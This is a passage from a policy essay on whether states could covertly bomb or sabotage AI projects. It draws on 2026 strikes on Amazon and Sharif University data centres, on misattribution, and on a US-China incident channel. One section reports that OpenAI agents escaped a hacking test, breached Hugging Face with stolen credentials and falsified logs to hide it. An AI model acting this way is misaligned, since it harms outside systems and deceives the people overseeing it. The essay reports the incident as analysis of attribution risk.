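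or a little over two hours. Running the copy takes far less hardware than training did. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold the whole model.

During training, developers regularly save the weights in case the hardware fails, so the owner can continue from the last saved copy on other chips.

Not every owner keeps copies elsewhere. Tajrishi wrote that the strike on Sharif had destroyed research data collected over decades. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reports that some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf lost data too. Secrecy also discourages copying, because each extra copy gives a spy another chance. A surprise strike well before the model was finished could therefore set a project back a long way. But a government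 that had read the published proposals to bomb AI projects would probably keep a copy elsewhere.

A bombed AI project would also keep its researchers, unless the attack killed them. Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice-president, wrote after the Sharif strike that "Iran's knowledge is not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs". Syria had spent about six years on its reactor and depended on North Korean help. An AI team that still had its code and a recent copy of the weights would mainly need new chips to resume work.

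A copy of an AI system could survive a strike, which makes the strike harder to keep quiet as well as harder to carry out successfully. Israel could tell Assad that it planned no further attack, because the reactor was gone. An attacker who suspected that a copy had survived could not honestly give the same assurance, because it would have to keep looking for the copy and perhaps strike again.

### Customers and staff

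Few people work in a data centre, and a strike at night might kill nobody. Nobody died inside Sharif, because classes had moved online. In this respect, a strike on an AI project could be easier to pass over in silence than the one on Al Kibar.

But far more people would notice the loss. After the airstrike on Sharif University in Tehran, an economics professor there told the Associated Press, "All web services of the university are down now" (Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026). Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's cloud computing sites on 1 March interrupted banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). A bank whose payments fail wants to know why, and the company that runs its computers has to give some answer.

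A strike would be easiest to pass over in silence if it hit a secret cluster used only to train models, which would have no outside customers and whose loss might go unnoticed. But the owner of a small hidden cluster has a good reason to put it in a data centre that does serve customers, because their usage would explain the electricity bill.

Staff could also let the story out. Suleiman kept the reactor secret even from most of the Syrian government, but an AI project needs researchers who have often studied or worked abroad and could leave for another job. After the Sharif strike, Fars accused Ali Sharifi Zarchi, a former Sharif professor turned dissident, of leaking the centre's coordinates. It offered no evidence, and he replied that the centre was marked on Google Maps. The accusation looks baseless, but it started a public argument about the target without any involvement from the attackers.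 It is hard to judge how well secret AI projects keep their staff quiet, because outsiders hear only about the failures.

### Who has claimed attacks on data centres

Amazon said on its public status page that two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck" on 1 March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted them. This was the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies. In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit data centres belonging to Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain, but bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* notes that nobody could independently verify this. In July they claimed a cruise missile attack on Amazon's main site in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data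 hub in Bahrain* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Target | What the attacker said | What the owner said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain | Iran confirmed the attack | Amazon reported the damage publicly |
| 6 April | Computing centre at Sharif University, Tehran | Neither the United States nor Israel claimed it | The university asked for condemnation abroad |
| April | Oracle in Dubai, Amazon in Bahrain | The Revolutionary Guards claimed both | Neither company commented at once |
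| July | Amazon's main site in Bahrain | The Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed it | Amazon did not confirm it |

Iran's claims of responsibility are weak evidence of whether a government would admit to a preventive strike. Iran wanted to pressure American companies and their hosts, which only works if they know who is attacking. A government that only wanted to stop a project would not need to claim responsibility.

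The Sharif strike is closer to Al Kibar. Neither Israel nor the United States said anything official about it. A week earlier, however, the Israeli army had announced that it hit a weapons research site at Imam Hossein University, according to Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards* (2026). Unofficial explanations for the Sharif strike appeared anyway, much as they did in September 2007. Business Today's *Why Iran's Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) mentions reports that the target may have been computing and AI systems linked to defence research.

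This silence had no visible effect on Iran. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) describes outrage among both supporters and opponents of the government, including an opposition activist who complained that the attacks gave the regime "a propaganda lifeline". But the three countries were already at war, so silence could not have prevented one. The case is therefore better evidence of how the owner of a bombed site responds than of what an attacker gains by staying silent.

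Amazon and Oracle said less than the university, at least after the later attacks. A company that wants to keep its customers and please its host government may prefer to say little. A commercial owner might therefore be easier for an attacker to keep quiet than a state, as long as the damage did not cut people off from their banks.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

Syria knew who had bombed Al Kibar because few air forces could have done it. Proposals for mutual assured AI malfunction rely heavily on cyber sabotage, which can be hard to trace, as an incident in July 2026 shows.

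On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not name the intruder, which iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* calls a "mystery attacker". Days of speculation followed. According to its later incident report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. It admitted this the next day. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that the models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills.

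OpenAI seems to have learned the truth almost by accident. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk the company gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which draws on a Reuters report.

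The mystery lasted only four days and ended when OpenAI confessed, but a government with a policy of silence would not confess. Hugging Face and OpenAI are also both Western companies that had no reason to suspect each other of an act of war. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, its government might have spent those four days assuming that the American government was behind the attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country's AI projects suffer ten serious, unexplained failures in a year, and that a rival caused one while the other nine were accidents. If investigators blame sabotage in 80 per cent of real cases and, wrongly, in 10 per cent of accidents, they will make on average 0.8 correct accusations and 0.9 false ones, so slightly more than half of their accusations will be wrong.

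If governments usually admitted their attacks, the lack of a claim would be some evidence of an accident. When they are usually silent, it is no evidence either way, and the victim has to guess. A supporter of sabotage might answer that doubt about the attacker also restrains the victim, as it seems to have restrained Syria's leaders after Suleiman's death. That holds if the victim wants an excuse to do nothing, but a frightened government in a race for superintelligence might want an excuse to retaliate.

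### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A private channel could reduce this danger, and the United States and China are building one. They first discussed AI risks at a high level in California in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that an American delegation went to Switzerland for further talks in 2024, but the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. That November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration had little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments.

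In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text uses the term "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

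EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the week after Bessent's speech, the result he stressed was an agreement that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. An air raid on a data centre, or a saboteur corrupting a training run, is an attack on AI and does not clearly fit either group.

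Leaders could still use the channel for that purpose, since the published wording does not prevent it. An American president could tell Xi that a fire at a Chinese data centre was not an American attack. He could also say that an attack was over and that he would not boast about it, as Olmert reportedly did through Erdogan.

That second kind of message is riskier now than it was in 2007. Olmert could expect Assad to keep it private, because publishing it would have drawn attention to the reactor. Xi would have no such reason for secrecy, and a recorded admission would be the best evidence he could take to the Security Council. A false denial would be worse, because if Washington used the channel to lie about an attack, Beijing would have no reason to believe the next message, which might be a real warning about an AI system out of control.

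If the target is a weak state, the attacker could send it assurances through a neighbour, as Israel is thought to have done through Turkey. The United States and Iran exchanged messages through Qatar and Pakistan in 2026, so go-betweens are not hard to find, but the attacker would have more difficulty making a credible promise.

### A weak state and a great power

The simple model used earlier for Assad compares C, the political cost of doing nothing, with W, the expected cost of retaliating. For AI it needs a third term. Assad could not get his reactor back by firing missiles at Israel. But a government that believes it is in a race for superintelligence might gain a good deal by wrecking the attacker's own data centres, because that would cancel the lead that the attack had created. Call this gain R. The victim then retaliates if

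C + R > W

The table applies this to three targets, again with invented numbers.

| Target | C if the attacker is silent | C if the attacker claims | R | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster in a weak state | 4 | 9 | 1 | 15 | No retaliation either way |
| Hidden cluster in a weaker state with many missiles | 4 | 12 | 1 | 10 | Retaliation only if the attacker claims the strike |
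| Main AI site of a great power | 8 | 16 | 10 | 15 | Retaliation either way |

The attacker's silence makes a difference only in the middle row. A weak state without friends would probably tolerate the attack whatever the attacker said, as Iraq did in 1981. The great power starts with a higher C, because everybody can see that its best-known data centre has been destroyed, and it has much more to gain from retaliating.

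Iran offers some evidence that C depends on publicity at home. After the first strikes on its campuses, the Revolutionary Guards declared American and Israeli-affiliated universities "legitimate targets". Mohammad Hossein Omid, the president of Tehran University, wrote to the Guards on behalf of 15 university heads to ask them not to attack any universities. After hardline media turned on him, he demanded retaliation in kind, according to Al Jazeera. The decision was not his, but a government leader who wanted restraint would have faced the same media. The attackers' silence about some of the strikes did not help Omid, because the media had already decided who was responsible.

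The result for a great power depends heavily on W. A war between the United States and China could become nuclear, and if W were 20 instead of 15, the victim would hold back after an unclaimed strike (8 + 10 = 18) and retaliate after a claimed one (16 + 10 = 26). The worse a war would be, the more both sides may want a way to avoid it. This is the best argument for silence, and Carson's history supports it, since the Soviet Union was a great power and Washington kept quiet about its pilots in Korea.

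But W is the cost of retaliating openly. A great power could also respond in kind by quietly sabotaging the attacker's data centres, at much less risk. If this cost 6, it would be worth doing in the last row of the table whatever the attacker said. Silence might then keep the two countries out of a war without ending the attacks, and each round of sabotage would create more chances to blame the wrong party for an accident.

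### What other governments would say

Most governments had little at stake in Al Kibar and could easily say nothing. A large data centre often has customers in several countries, as Iran's strikes on Amazon showed. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes disruption to financial and business services across the region. Governments whose banks had stopped working would find it awkward to say they lacked information.

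People outside government would also speak up. Physics World reported that scientists had published an open letter condemning the destruction of Iranian research institutions, including Sharif. Scientists are more likely to defend a university laboratory than a secret reactor, and the people running an AI project can usually describe it as a laboratory.

Governments might still welcome the loss of a project they feared, as some Arab states may have done in 2007. Washington and Beijing now both say publicly that advanced AI carries serious risks. Smaller countries that cannot build such systems might be glad if someone stopped one without asking their approval. Such a reaction is plausible for a reckless project in an isolated state, but much less so for an American or Chinese company with investors and customers around the world. Even then, their silence would have little legal weight, as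 the dispute over Al Kibar shows.

### What silence would cost an agreement

If governments adopted rules on AI, and one of them destroyed a cluster that broke the rules but said nothing, there would be no public finding that anybody had cheated. The Council in MIRI's draft reviews each attack afterwards, but it cannot review an attack that no member admits. Other members would see a burnt-out data centre, with no explanation from the attacker or the host government.

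Israel's intelligence about Al Kibar was right, although inspectors did not confirm it until 2026. Governments also make mistakes, as the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 showed. If an attacker bombed a harmless data centre and stayed silent, nobody could hold it to account, and the attacker itself might not learn of the mistake. Explanations for the Sharif strike still rest on press reports and a student newsletter's claim that parts of the campus did drone research.

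The evidence would also disappear faster than it did in Syria. Assad's men needed weeks to clear Al Kibar, and inspectors still found uranium particles in 2008 and fuel rods in 2026. An owner can delete a model in minutes, and swabbing the site will not reveal that it existed. Inspectors could learn from damaged chips how much computing power the owner had, but not what the owner was training. The best proof would probably be whatever the attacker's spies had copied beforehand. A silent attacker would keep that secret, as Israel at first did with the photographs from Othman's computer.

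Other developers would learn little from an unexplained attack. The governments that matter would probably work out who did it, but the reason would be harder to see than it was for Iran after 2007. The purpose of a secret reactor built like the one at Yongbyon is clear, whereas the same data centre could be training a forbidden model, running automated researchers or answering customers' questions. A rival that did not know which of these had provoked the attack would not know what to stop doing.

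Delaying disclosure would avoid some of these problems. In 2007 Bush wanted to wait and then reveal the strike, and Washington's disclosure the following April did not provoke Syria. MIRI's draft lets the attacker wait until security permits a statement. Meanwhile, the attacker could give its evidence to inspectors in confidence, before the owner could clean up the site. The IAEA asked for roughly this when it complained that it had received the intelligence on Al Kibar too late.

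Inspectors who received such a file would have to ask the owner for access, and that request might make the strike public. Keeping the file sealed for a month or two would preserve the silence through the most dangerous period, but by then a careful owner would have deleted everything. The attacker would also need somebody to give the file to, and no international agency has the job of inspecting AI projects.
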